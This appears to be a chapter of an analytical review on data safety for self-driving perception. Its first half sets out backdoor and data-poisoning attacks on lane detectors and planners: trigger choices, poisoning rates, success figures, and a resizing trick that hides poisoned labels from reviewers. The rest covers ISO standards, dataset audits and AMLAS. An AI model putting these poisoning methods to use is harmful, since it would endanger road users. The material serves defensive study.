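Han and colleagues applied the idea to lane detection in 2022. They assumed an attacker who works for a data vendor or annotation service and does not know which detector the developer will train. They altered 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 of TuSimple's 3,626 training images by adding the traffic cones and bending a lane boundary in the wrong direction. They then trained four detectors on each version and tested them on 50 clean images and on the same 50 with cones added.

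They measured the angle in the picture between the direction from the car to the true far end of its lane and the direction from the car to the predicted far end. The figures below for poisoned detectors are averages over the five amounts of poisoning.

| Detector | Untampered, with cones | Poisoned, clean images | Poisoned, with cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 0.8° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 0.6° | 25.7° |
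| UltraFast | 0.8° | 0.5° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 2.7° | 24.0° |

The cones had little effect on an unpoisoned detector. Poisoning 20 images, or 0.55% of the training set, was enough to produce average errors of 15.8 to 24.6 degrees, and poisoning five times as many added at most 5 degrees.

Poisoning barely changed clean accuracy for two of the detectors. With 100 poisoned images, LaneATT scored 95.59% (95.38% untampered) and UltraFast 95.54% (95.82% untampered). PolyLaneNet fell from 89.77% to 87.81%, and SCNN ranged from 92.60% to 94.06% across the five amounts of poisoning. A developer might notice a two-point loss, but only by comparison with an untampered network, which someone who has only the poisoned dataset does not have.

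The angles in the table come from points in the camera image, so they are not the car's heading errors. Suppose the far end of the lane appears 440 pixels above the car's position in the image. An angle of 23 degrees then puts the predicted end 187 pixels to the side. With a plausible focal length of 1,000 pixels, that point is only about 10.6 degrees to the side on the real road. This is still far more than the steady error of roughly 0.6 degrees that takes a car over the line before an average driver reacts.

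Han and colleagues also ran outdoor tests with a small unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo test car. The ground vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees at the roadside. Han and colleagues do not report how many runs they made or how many failed, so the test shows that the fault can affect the steering but not how often it does.

The security researchers' case rests mostly on this study. The attacker needed few images and no knowledge of the detector, and ordinary testing gave little sign of the attack. Every car running the same network would have the same backdoor. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that ruining a model's general performance usually requires access to much of the data, whereas causing a specific error can take only a few well-chosen samples.

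### Labels that turn wrong when the image shrinks

A careful reviewer could catch the images described so far because their labels visibly depart from the painted line. Han and colleagues therefore also tested poisoned images whose labels look correct.

The attack exploits the resizing step between the annotator and the network. A TuSimple image has 16 pixels for every one in the 320 by 180 version that PolyLaneNet receives, and some common resizing methods calculate each new pixel from only a few of those 16. Changes too slight for a person to notice at full size can therefore dominate the smaller image, so the two images can show different scenes. The reviewer sees a correctly labelled right-hand bend with no cones, while the network receives a left-hand bend with cones, still labelled as a right-hand bend.

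Detectors trained on such images were off by an average of 21.3 to 34.9 degrees when the cones were present. On clean images, their angles were within 0.2 degrees of those from untampered detectors, and their accuracy was at most 0.6 points lower.

The trick works only if the attacker knows or guesses how the developer's software resizes images. Guessing is not hard, because most of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues examined use one of two standard methods. A reviewer can see the mismatch by looking at the resized image, but few would, since resizing usually happens inside the training software and annotation services inspect the originals.

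### Triggers that survive a change of view

As a car approaches a pair of cones, they change size, position and shape in the image, and sun or rain alters their colours. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore argued in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) that a backdoor tied to one fixed appearance would often fail on the road. Their attack, BadLANE, uses mud-like patches with no fixed shape or position, on the road or on the camera lens. They poisoned 10% of TuSimple's training images, about 363, and taught the detectors to shift every line 60 pixels sideways.

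Zhang and colleagues also changed the measure of attack success, to the share of lane points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the planted false position. Han and colleagues, who measured an angle, had rejected a success rate based on lane points because their attack bends only the lane the car is in, while the rate covers every line in the picture. Zhang and colleagues replied that a bigger angle does not mean the network has learned the intended error. Both objections are reasonable, but the figures from the two studies are not comparable because the measures differ.

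However, Zhang and colleagues reran the cone attack with their own measure. The averages below cover the original setting and eight changes in the trigger's position, shape, size or viewing angle, or in the weather and light.

| Detector | Clean accuracy, untampered | Clean accuracy, BadLANE | Success, BadLANE | Success, cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 95.78% | 95.01% | 92.78% | 70.47% |
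| UltraFast v2 | 95.95% | 95.70% | 91.69% | 70.86% |
| PolyLaneNet | 91.13% | 89.04% | 83.35% | 67.25% |
| RESA | 96.77% | 96.53% | 95.16% | 72.44% |

The success scores are easy to misread because the scale does not start at zero. One of the comparison attacks, a white square in the corner of the image, scored about 53% on PolyLaneNet in all nine settings, which suggests that it had no effect. The scoring probably counts a match in every image row where neither the label nor the prediction has a lane point. If 53% means failure and 95% means complete success, the cones' 70.47% on LaneATT is about 42% of the full effect, and BadLANE's 92.78% is about 95%. On the same assumption, the cones failed completely in simulated sunlight, where they scored 51.36%.

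Ten pictures of mud that were not used in training also triggered BadLANE's backdoor. This helps an attacker, who does not need to reproduce an exact pattern, but it also means that ordinary dirt could trigger the backdoor during testing and reveal it.

In the driving test, a small robot with a poisoned LaneATT detector drove at 1 km/h along a straight stretch of indoor track. Zhang and colleagues found that it left its lane in 4 of 60 runs on a clean track, 55 of 60 with mud-patterned stickers on the track and 49 of 60 with dirt on the lens. These counts show how often the robot failed, which the ground vehicle's collision with the trees does not, but a car at 108 km/h travels 108 times as fast as the robot did.

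### Natural-looking triggers on busier roads

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, objected that a person could easily spot the earlier triggers in the training images. In their attack, DBALD, an image generator adds a small patch of mud or a traffic cone that matches its surroundings. They again poisoned 10% of the data, but tested on CULane's crowded city scenes as well as on TuSimple. The success rates below are all for mud. Each is an average over different planted errors, in which lane lines vanish, shift sideways or, on CULane only, rotate.

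| Dataset | Detector | Clean accuracy, untampered | Clean accuracy, DBALD | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CULane | LaneATT | 75.01% | 74.20% | 76.41% |
| CULane | ADNet | 85.51% | 82.37% | 66.50% |
| CULane | SCNN | 69.75% | 68.75% | 70.74% |
| CULane | RESA | 78.98% | 77.39% | 73.39% |
| TuSimple | LaneATT | 96.81% | 95.72% | 90.84% |
| TuSimple | ADNet | 96.87% | 96.61% | 80.66% |
| TuSimple | SCNN | 93.78% | 92.28% | 93.54% |
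| TuSimple | RESA | 96.81% | 96.67% | 95.43% |

Clean accuracy usually fell by 0.1 to 1.6 points, but it fell by 3.1 points for ADNet on CULane. ADNet was also the detector most resistant to the attack on both datasets.

The CULane success rates are harder to interpret than the TuSimple ones. A plain white square in the corner scored 66.93% with SCNN, about four points below DBALD. An untampered SCNN also gets about 30% of lane points wrong on CULane, so it would presumably miss some lines even without a backdoor. Liao and colleagues do not report how untampered detectors score on the triggered images, so it is unclear how much of each success rate the poisoning caused.

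The physical test used photographs of real cones on closed roads, taken by day and by night. The attack on the poisoned LaneATT had a success rate of 57% on 100 of these images, and 62% on a smaller set of 50 images with real mud. Under the study's definition, these scores also count lane points, so 57% need not mean that the detector failed on 57 of the 100 images. The result does show that the attack is weaker in physical conditions than in the digital test, where its success rate was 74.19% with the same detector and the same planted error.

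Ordinary gaps in a dataset may make poisoning easier. Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in only 129 clean images and mud-like textures in none, so the training data contained few or no examples that contradicted the planted rule. Adding correctly labelled images of dirty roads and road works would improve a dataset anyway, and might also make such triggers harder to plant, although none of these studies tested that.

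### Planners and models that answer in words

More recent work targets planners and end-to-end models instead of lane detection. *BadDreamer* (2026) poisons a world model, a network that predicts how the scene ahead will develop and passes its prediction to a planner. The trigger is a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, and the poisoned training videos teach the model to predict a future without that rider. Given a correct prediction, the planner steers around the oncoming rider. With the poisoned model, the attack succeeded from prediction through to planned path in 86.2% of cases. On clean scenes, the error in predicted paths was comparable to that of an untampered model.

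Two look-alikes of the trigger cause the same failure less often: a rider in blue clothes does so in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. *BadDreamer* presents this as evidence that the backdoor is specific to its trigger. These failures could also help a tester find the backdoor, because a planner that ignores a quarter of ordinary riders would probably be noticed in city traffic. Checking the dataset is difficult because a world model learns from the video frames that come next, so a reviewer has to notice that someone has altered the video itself.

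Planners can also learn a trigger that no single frame contains. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) poisons planners that learn from recorded driving and uses the manoeuvres of surrounding cars as the trigger. Each frame can look ordinary while the sequence is unusual, so frame-by-frame inspection would miss the trigger. Such triggers are hard to distinguish from normal traffic, and simply adding the trigger manoeuvres to the training data made the backdoor activate in many situations where it should not have.

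Attackers can place triggers in text as well as images when they target vision-language driving models. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti in the scene with text triggers that work across languages, so a reviewer would have to check both the images and the text in the dataset. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections as triggers. Wet roads and windscreens produce reflections naturally, so a reviewer has little reason to suspect an odd one in a training image.

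### From test images to traffic

The lane detection experiments used public datasets that are small by industrial standards, and it is unclear how their results scale. Twenty poisoned images were enough in a set of 3,626. If the attack depends on the share of poisoned images, a set of 616,000 frames would require about 3,400. If it depends on the number of poisoned images, a few dozen might still be enough. None of the lane studies varied the dataset size enough to determine which is true, and the difference matters a great deal to a company with millions of images.

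BadLANE and DBALD also assume far more poisoning than Han and colleagues needed. At a 10% poisoning rate, a reviewer who opened 50 random training images would see about five poisoned ones. Both attacks still had some effect at 1%. At that rate, BadLANE's success rates ranged from 66.82% to 88.20%, on the scale where a failed attack scores about 53%, and DBALD's were 64.27% for LaneATT and 68.23% for RESA. Clean accuracy at 1% poisoning was close to normal or slightly above it, except for a 1.2-point drop for PolyLaneNet.

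Some of these attacks rely on knowledge that a real attacker might not have. Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which detector the victim will use and can study a copy. Zhang and colleagues say that their attacker needs only the training images, but one step of their method relies on a clean detector of the same type as the victim's. This knowledge seems to help only modestly. When Liao and colleagues dropped the assumption and placed the trigger at random, the success rate of their line-shifting attack on the RESA detector fell from 76.86% to 69.37%.

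The largest gap in these studies is that they did not test whether a production car would follow a wrongly detected lane line. Most of the tests scored single pictures, and in the closed-loop trials, where the network's output controlled the steering, the vehicles that left their lane were small robots. A real car also has smoothing, other sensors and perhaps an attentive driver to limit the error. But at 108 km/h an object that becomes visible 30 m ahead stays in view for one second, and a car following a line tilted by 5 degrees would leave its lane in about a third of that time.

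Security researchers can fairly answer that nobody has shown the contrary either, and that the backdoors survived the clean-up methods tested in the three lane studies. The experiments show that a few planted images can create a fault that ordinary accuracy tests largely miss, but not how likely such a fault is to cause a crash.

### Poisoned data and painted roads

*Safety2Drive* (2025), a set of test scenarios for automated driving, lists backdoors alongside two kinds of attack that don't require tampering with the training data. Digital attacks alter the image after the camera has taken it, and physical attacks alter something in the street.

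*UniAda* (2026), a digital attack, calculates changes to the camera images that finished driving models receive. On simulated videos, it caused an average steering error of about 29.2 degrees in one model, while a simple older method caused about 1 degree in the same model. Neither method changed the training data.

Someone who attacks a finished network has to search for a pattern that exploits its existing weaknesses, and so has little control over what the pattern looks like. Han and colleagues argue that such patterns tend to look strange on a real road and may work on one road but fail on another. Someone who can poison the training data can choose the trigger first, including an everyday object, and training then makes the network vulnerable to it. However, this attacker needs access to the data long before the car is on the road.

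Investigators can distinguish poisoning from a general weakness by showing the same picture to a second network, trained on data they trust. If both networks fail, the cause is probably a general weakness or a pattern that exploits one. If only the suspect network fails, its training is the more likely cause. Han and colleagues made this comparison, and their untampered detectors stayed within about 3 degrees despite the cones. In the robot trial, Zhang and colleagues varied the track and the lens but always used the poisoned detector, so they could not rule out that large mud stickers would also have disturbed an untampered one. Other researchers have misled untampered lane detectors with patterns that look like road dirt.

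The remedies differ as well. Making a network less sensitive to odd patterns should help against attacks on the finished model, but Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even then. Developers train a network to recognise particular objects and respond to them in particular ways, and a backdoor uses the same ability.

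## The view that the dataset should be engineered as a safety part

Anyone who cleans a dataset or searches it for planted images needs to know what a correct one looks like. Developers often lack a full description, and annotators may receive only part of what exists, as Saeeda and colleagues were told. Some safety engineers therefore want to engineer datasets as safety parts, like brakes. A brake supplier works from a drawing with tolerances, analyses how the part could fail, measures samples from each batch and keeps records that link every batch to its tests.

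The engineers' main argument is that training data serves as a specification, because a neural network learns from its examples how to choose between two lane lines. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) accept that this is part of the appeal of machine learning, because developers do not have to spell everything out, but add that it becomes a serious problem for rare events such as accidents. A developer who keeps adding images until the test score stops rising may never notice that none of them shows an exit with worn paint.

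### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 is the oldest of the three relevant standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers malfunctions, meaning hardware or software that departs from its specification. Engineers rate each hazard on its severity (S1 to S3), how often the situation arises (exposure, E1 to E4) and how hard it is for the driver to prevent harm (controllability, C1 to C3). A table then gives a grade from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM.

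Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system and use lane keeping to show where ISO 26262 stops applying. No driver can control a violent pull on the steering, so that hazard is rated ASIL D, but a simple limit on steering force deals with it without any camera or network. A gentle drift out of the lane stays within that limit, but the driver can probably correct it, so it is usually rated QM. A wrong lane label would typically cause a gentle drift, so in a driver-assistance car the training data can fall outside ISO 26262 altogether.

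Under ISO 26262, engineers also take the car's specification as given and are expected to fix every error they find. Werling and colleagues consider this unworkable for perception because no current system can locate every pedestrian within 50 m to the nearest metre under every combination of conditions, however many errors its makers fix.

ISO 21448 deals with cars that work as built but are not safe enough. Engineers test the known conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, search for others and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, they may require that the new system be at least as safe as the one it replaces, or that its benefits outweigh the risks it adds. For the gentle drift, Werling and colleagues suggest an illustrative limit of one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, which a company could show it meets through road tests.

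ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to different ratings of the same hazard. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm analysed a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the system misjudges a road, the driver may let go at the wrong moment. They rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible, but S2 and C2 under ISO 21448, which meant they had to assess the remaining risk.

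ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends this work to artificial intelligence, mainly machine learning. It applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties that engineers can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk, but it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. By February 2026, ISO had marked the document for revision.

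At a motorway exit, the three would apply to different faults:

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | A memory fault changes the coordinates of a lane line |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as built but not well enough | The network follows a bold exit line because the through lane's line is faint |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning and its data | Annotators marked the exit line as the lane boundary in similar images |

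### The dataset lifecycle

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour and colleagues, describes the lifecycle that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends. Engineers usually draw it as a V, with the planning stages down the left side and the matching checks up the right.

In the first stage, engineers derive the dataset's requirements from the car's safety needs and its operational design domain. In the design stage, they decide which images to collect on the road, which to simulate and which to produce by altering existing ones. They also decide what to record about each image, such as the weather, the location and the camera's calibration. In the implementation stage, they collect, clean and label the data.

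Verification then compares the finished dataset with its written requirements. Validation tests whether the dataset serves its purpose, for instance by running a network trained on it through realistic scenes. A dataset can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements are incomplete.

Maintenance continues after the cars are on the road. Developers watch for signs that conditions have changed, such as camera images that look less and less like the training images, or a network that becomes less confident. They then update the dataset. After each update they must revisit earlier checks, because retraining can unpredictably disrupt behaviour that engineers have already verified. A data flywheel changes the dataset constantly, and Abbaspour and colleagues call keeping up with that pace a primary challenge.

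### Nine dataset properties

ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine properties as a starting point for dataset requirements. The meanings below follow the working definitions Abbaspour and colleagues used to review published datasets, and the lane examples are illustrations.

| Property | Working meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels follow a written rule, with a known error rate | Lines sit 10 pixels to the left of the paint |
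| Completeness | All required scenes and records are present | There are no exits at night |
| Correctness | The data matches the real thing it stands for | Simulated wet roads do not reflect headlights |
| Independence | Training and test data do not share sources that give away the answers | The same exit appears in both |
| Integrity | Storage and processing have not corrupted the data | Software shrinks the images but not the labels |
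| Representativeness | The mix of scenes fits the operational design domain | Nearly all the exits are in one city |
| Temporality | The data is still up to date | The road authority has since changed its markings |
| Traceability | Engineers can reconstruct which data they used, and how | Nobody knows which labels trained the released network |
| Verifiability | Others can check a claim by an objective procedure | The supplier promises "high quality" and gives no test |

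Some of these properties conflict. Exits make up a small part of motorway driving, so a dataset that mirrors ordinary driving has few of them. The network may need far more, because exits are where it is most likely to choose the wrong line. Engineers have to decide on the mix and record their reasons.

Integrity has a narrower meaning here than in computer security. The working definition covers corruption and processing errors, but not deliberately altered labels. Abbaspour and colleagues leave it to future research to protect the data against unauthorised changes, although established tools such as digital signatures can provide some of that protection.

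### Looking for hazards in data

Brake engineers analyse how a part could fail before they build it, and ISO/PAS 8800 recommends similar analyses for a dataset's requirements, design and implementation. Abbaspour and colleagues discuss four methods, all of which predate modern machine learning. The examples here apply them to the motorway exit.

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, experts go through a plan with a list of guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". Suppose the plan is to include images of exits with the through lane's boundary labeled. "No" leads the experts to ask whether any were taken at night, "less" whether enough of them show worn paint, and "wrong" whether an annotator could follow the exit line by mistake. The method finds gaps early, but it takes a lot of work and depends on what the experts can imagine.

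A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. The car leaves its lane at an exit only if the detector selects the wrong line and the driver doesn't correct the error. The detector may select the wrong line because the labels were wrong, there were too few exit images, or compression removed the faint paint. Where several things must all go wrong, engineers can multiply their probabilities if the causes are independent. Where any one of them is enough, they can add the probabilities if these are small. However, they can only draw a tree for an accident that someone has already thought of.

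Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction. Engineers take one part or step, list the ways it could go wrong and follow the effects forward. For the step that projects map lines into camera images, the list would include a misaligned camera, which shifts the labels sideways. FMEA gives detailed results that engineers can act on, but it treats failures one at a time, so it can miss combinations.

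System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), from Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding unsafe actions in the way people and machines control each other, even when nothing has broken. For example, a labelling team might change its rule for exits while the training team continues to combine old and new labels. Both teams follow their instructions, but the network learns from contradictory examples. STPA can find such problems between teams, but it takes expertise and produces more scenarios than engineers can easily rank.

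### Requirements that a computer can count

Abbaspour and colleagues work through two requirements in detail. The first calls for at least 10,000 training and validation images, all fully labelled, for a network that classifies every pixel. A set of 11,000 passes if every image is fully labelled. A set of 9,000 fails because it is too small. A set of 11,000 with only 9,500 labelled also fails, because 1,500 images have no labels.

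The second requirement is that no labelled pedestrian may be more than 70% hidden. The tests concentrate on values around the limit, where 69.9% and 70.0% pass and 70.1% fails. A pedestrian recorded as 70.0% hidden also fails if the annotator miscalculated the figure.

Checks like these take little effort to run and repeat, and they catch mistakes such as a missing batch of labels, but they cannot show that the images are varied or the labels correct. Ten thousand copies of one labelled image would meet the first requirement. CULane has almost nine times the minimum number of images, but only if its many near-duplicates count. Abbaspour and colleagues expect reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain, but they show no calculation that leads to that number.

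Someone has to look at the picture again to catch the incorrectly recorded 70.0%, because no program can tell from the number alone that the annotator made a mistake. The requirement also does not specify what to do with a pedestrian who is 80% hidden. If annotators keep the image but skip that person, they create a missing label.

Abbaspour and colleagues supplement the counts with "error guessing", in which experienced engineers list mistakes they have seen. Their example is a shadow that a network wrongly detects as an obstacle. Engineers would find or simulate such shadows and add them to the test images.

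### From a motorway exit to a label check

The following example uses illustrative round numbers, and a real project would have to measure its own. It starts with a hazard and ends with a check that two annotators can carry out.

The hazard is that the car follows the exit's line instead of its own lane boundary and drifts toward the barrier. The car again has 0.9 m to spare on each side. Engineers set aside 0.6 m of this for wind, imperfect steering and the driver's reaction, so the vehicle requirement is that the planned path stays within 0.3 m of the lane's centre all the way past the exit.

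Since the path shifts with the boundaries, each boundary must be within 0.3 m of its true position. The engineers allow 0.1 m for the network's own errors, 0.1 m for labels that are slightly out of place and 0.1 m for labels on the wrong line.

The last two amounts become dataset requirements. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 0.1 m at a distance of 30 m covers 1,000 × 0.1 / 30, or about 3.3 pixels, so a label at that distance must lie within 3 pixels of the paint. The limit on labels that follow the wrong line comes from the earlier result p = qd. If the two lines are 2 m apart and 5% of the labels follow the wrong one, the output of a network trained on squared error shifts by 0.1 m. A network that picks the most likely line tolerates more wrong labels, so a limit of 5% is enough for both types of network.

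As before, the relevant share is the share among images that the network processes similarly. The engineers might divide the exits by side (left or right), light (day or night), surface (dry or wet) and paint (fresh or worn), which gives 16 groups. Each group needs its own images and a separate check.

To check the labels, a second annotator marks the boundary in randomly chosen images without seeing the first label. A label fails if it is more than 3 pixels off at 30 m or follows the wrong line. Where the two annotators disagree, they should discuss the image with a third person. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which three eye specialists labelled scans first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. Switching to discussion cut the same model's errors by 30%.

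### How many labels to check

Suppose a share p of the labels is wrong and an auditor picks labels at random. Each one is correct with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing no error in n labels is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To support a claim with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3/p. The last column below applies the rule separately to each of the 16 groups of exits.

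| Claimed error rate is below | Faultless labels needed | For 16 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 944 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,784 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 47,920 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 479,296 |

About 3,000 labels with no errors therefore support, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1% or more, a sample this clean would occur at most one time in 20. If the auditor finds one error, the same claim needs about 4,740 labels. Checking the 5% limit in the lane example needs far fewer labels, under 1,000 for all the exits.

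A confidence limit is stricter than a best estimate, so engineers need to say which one they are using. In one example, Werling and colleagues estimate a failure rate of 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, for a sensor that misses none of 1,000 pedestrians. The sampling rule supports only the claim that the rate is below about 0.3%.

The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, 2,995 clean labels can show only that the error rate is below 0.125%. Similar images are a bigger problem. At 20 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames show two and a half minutes of road, and an annotator who misunderstood one exit may have labelled all of its frames wrongly. The sample should therefore come from many places and drives.

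A low error rate does not rule out poisoning. The 50 planted images in the earlier CULane example would make up only 0.056% of the dataset, so a dataset containing all of them could still meet an error limit of 0.1%.

### The AMLAS method

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to turn such requirements and checks into a safety case. Its six stages cover the scope of the case, the safety requirements, the data, training, verification and installation in the finished system. At the end of each stage, engineers write an argument linking their claims to the evidence, and together these arguments form the safety case for the learned component.

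In the data stage, engineers write requirements for the dataset's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They also have to explain why meeting these requirements would make a safe network possible, and keep a log of how they collected and processed the data. To check accuracy, they can have experts review a sample of the labels or use several data sources, so that one faulty sensor does not affect all the data.

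AMLAS calls for three separate datasets. Developers train on the first and test their own work on the second. A different group collects the third and keeps it hidden from the developers. That group tries to find realistic ways to make the network fail, so it looks for difficult combinations such as fog, ice and a car on the wrong side of the road.

Collecting images for every combination of conditions is impractical even for a simple task. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, each of which would need images. AMLAS requires engineers to find the combinations that have no images and explain why each gap is acceptable.

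Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee that a network will meet its safety requirements, so tests of the network and the complete system have to follow.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator, and published the software, the data and the full argument. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that do not resemble the training data.

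The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. From these they derived targets for the network and then 20 data requirements. For example, the images had to show pedestrians 10 to 100 m away, some of them partly hidden. Each label had to be a box that contained the whole pedestrian and was at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. A matrix shows which data requirements support which target, so a reader can trace a number in the test results back to a hazard.

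The simulator produced 4,928 scenes with a pedestrian and 100 with a simple shape such as a cone or a cube. Borg and colleagues used different human figures in each of the three datasets and kept the only child figure for the final tests.

| Measure | Target | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
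| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The anomaly detector brought false alarms below the limit, but it also rejected real pedestrians, raising the number missed within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. The percentages in the first row are lower than the true detection rates because Borg and colleagues divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Of the pedestrians present, the network found 99.9% on its own and 98.0% with the anomaly detector.

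With the anomaly detector on, SMIRK missed 226 of 1,031 partly hidden pedestrians (22%), a weakness that doesn't show in the averages. Borg and colleagues still concluded that it met all its requirements, because the 93% target applied to all the images together and only 0.5% of them showed a partly hidden pedestrian. They did record the problem in a log of known errors. In 25 simulated drives toward a pedestrian, the car braked every time but hit the pedestrian twice, once at almost its full speed of 16 m/s.

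Borg and colleagues list many gaps in SMIRK. Its operational design domain is a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Every pedestrian looks the same to the simulated radar. The images contain only what the team put there, so they include very few objects that the network could confuse with a person. The team gave security low priority because ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks. They also warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

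SMIRK also does not show how to establish that human annotators have labelled real roads correctly. This gap matters more for lane detection, since checking those labels is the hardest part of the lane example. SMIRK's simulator generated the labels, so they were correct by construction, and the team only had to look at a sample to confirm this. The project does show that a small team can trace a hazard to a data requirement and a test result.

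### Missing numbers and paper evidence

One criticism of this approach is that the standards require engineers to set targets without specifying what those targets should be. Werling and colleagues find ISO 21448 vague on how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole car into an acceptable error rate for one component. They add that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already done this. They limit their criticism to Level 3 and above. At lower levels, the driver is a fallback, and a company can test a more modest target on the road.

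Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's 93% target from the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues had used it only as an example, and then confirmed in simulation that it worked for SMIRK. Such a test can show that a target is good enough for a particular system, but the 93% figure did not come from an analysis of how many missed pedestrians would be acceptable.

Defenders of the standards can reply that no single number would suit every car. A lane-keeping aid with an attentive driver can tolerate more errors than one that lets the driver read. AMLAS therefore leaves acceptable risk to regulators and experts in each field, and lowers the demands on the network if other parts of the car can back it up. Werling and colleagues also show that the missing step is possible, since BMW estimated the risk of its whole system from measurements of its parts. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves much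 of the choice of target to the company that has to meet it.

The other criticism is that documentation can be mistaken for evidence. Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed the documentation of well-known public datasets and found careful accounts of sensor calibration and scoring, but claims of "high quality" or "diverse" data often came without an audit of the labels or a target for coverage. Their own review has a similar limit, because it counted a property as addressed if the documentation described at least one suitable measure. On that basis, KITTI did well on correctness and integrity and received partial credit for accuracy. Reading the documentation could not have revealed the unlabelled objects that Penquitt and colleagues found by having people inspect the images.

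The best answer to this criticism is that a detailed safety case gives critics something to check. Anyone can find SMIRK's 22% miss rate for partly hidden pedestrians in its published results and dispute the conclusion that it met its requirements. Reporting only the overall score would have hidden the problem. But critics can check a safety case only if they can read it, and companies may not want them to. The industrial partners in SMIRK were so worried about liability that Borg and colleagues had to remove most of the information about who had contributed what, even though the system would only ever run in a simulator.

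## The view that the vehicle should tolerate wrong perception

No data check catches every fault, and even a network trained on perfect labels makes mistakes. Some engineers therefore assume that every car will sometimes misplace lane lines, and they want the rest of the car to detect the error or limit the harm. Such a safeguard is attractive because it does not depend on knowing the cause. A careless label, a planted trigger and a low sun can all move a line to the same wrong place, and one check may catch all three.

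### Other sensors and the map

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, combines cameras with lidar and radar, which measures the distance and speed of objects from radio echoes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the reasons: lidar captures three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

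These sensors help most with solid objects. If the camera network misses a stopped lorry, lidar can still measure it. Automotive radar generally cannot detect lane lines, which are thin layers of paint with almost no shape. Lidar often can, because fresh paint reflects more laser light than asphalt does, but worn paint is hard for both lidar and cameras to detect.

An extra sensor also does not help if the software does not act on its data. The car in the Mountain View crash had radar, but its automatic braking did not react to the crash attenuator.

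The car can check the detected lane lines directly against a stored map. It estimates its position, looks up the lane boundaries recorded there and measures how far the detected lines are from them. In the motorway exit example, the gap could reach 2 m. Smaller errors are harder to catch. If the position estimate can be off by 0.3 m and the map by 0.1 m, the software has to ignore gaps of up to 0.4 m to avoid repeated false alarms.

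Waymo treats its maps as another input alongside the sensors and finds them especially helpful in poor visibility. But maps go out of date, so at road works the camera may be right and the map wrong. The disagreement alone does not show which is correct. A third source can resolve it, provided that source does not have the same fault as the one that is wrong.

### Checks on the lines themselves

Software can also check detected lane lines against simple facts about roads. Paint does not move, so the lines in one frame should match those in the previous frame after correcting for the car's own motion. At 30 m/s and 20 frames a second, the car travels 1.5 m between frames. A detected line that jumps half a metre sideways over that distance is probably wrong.

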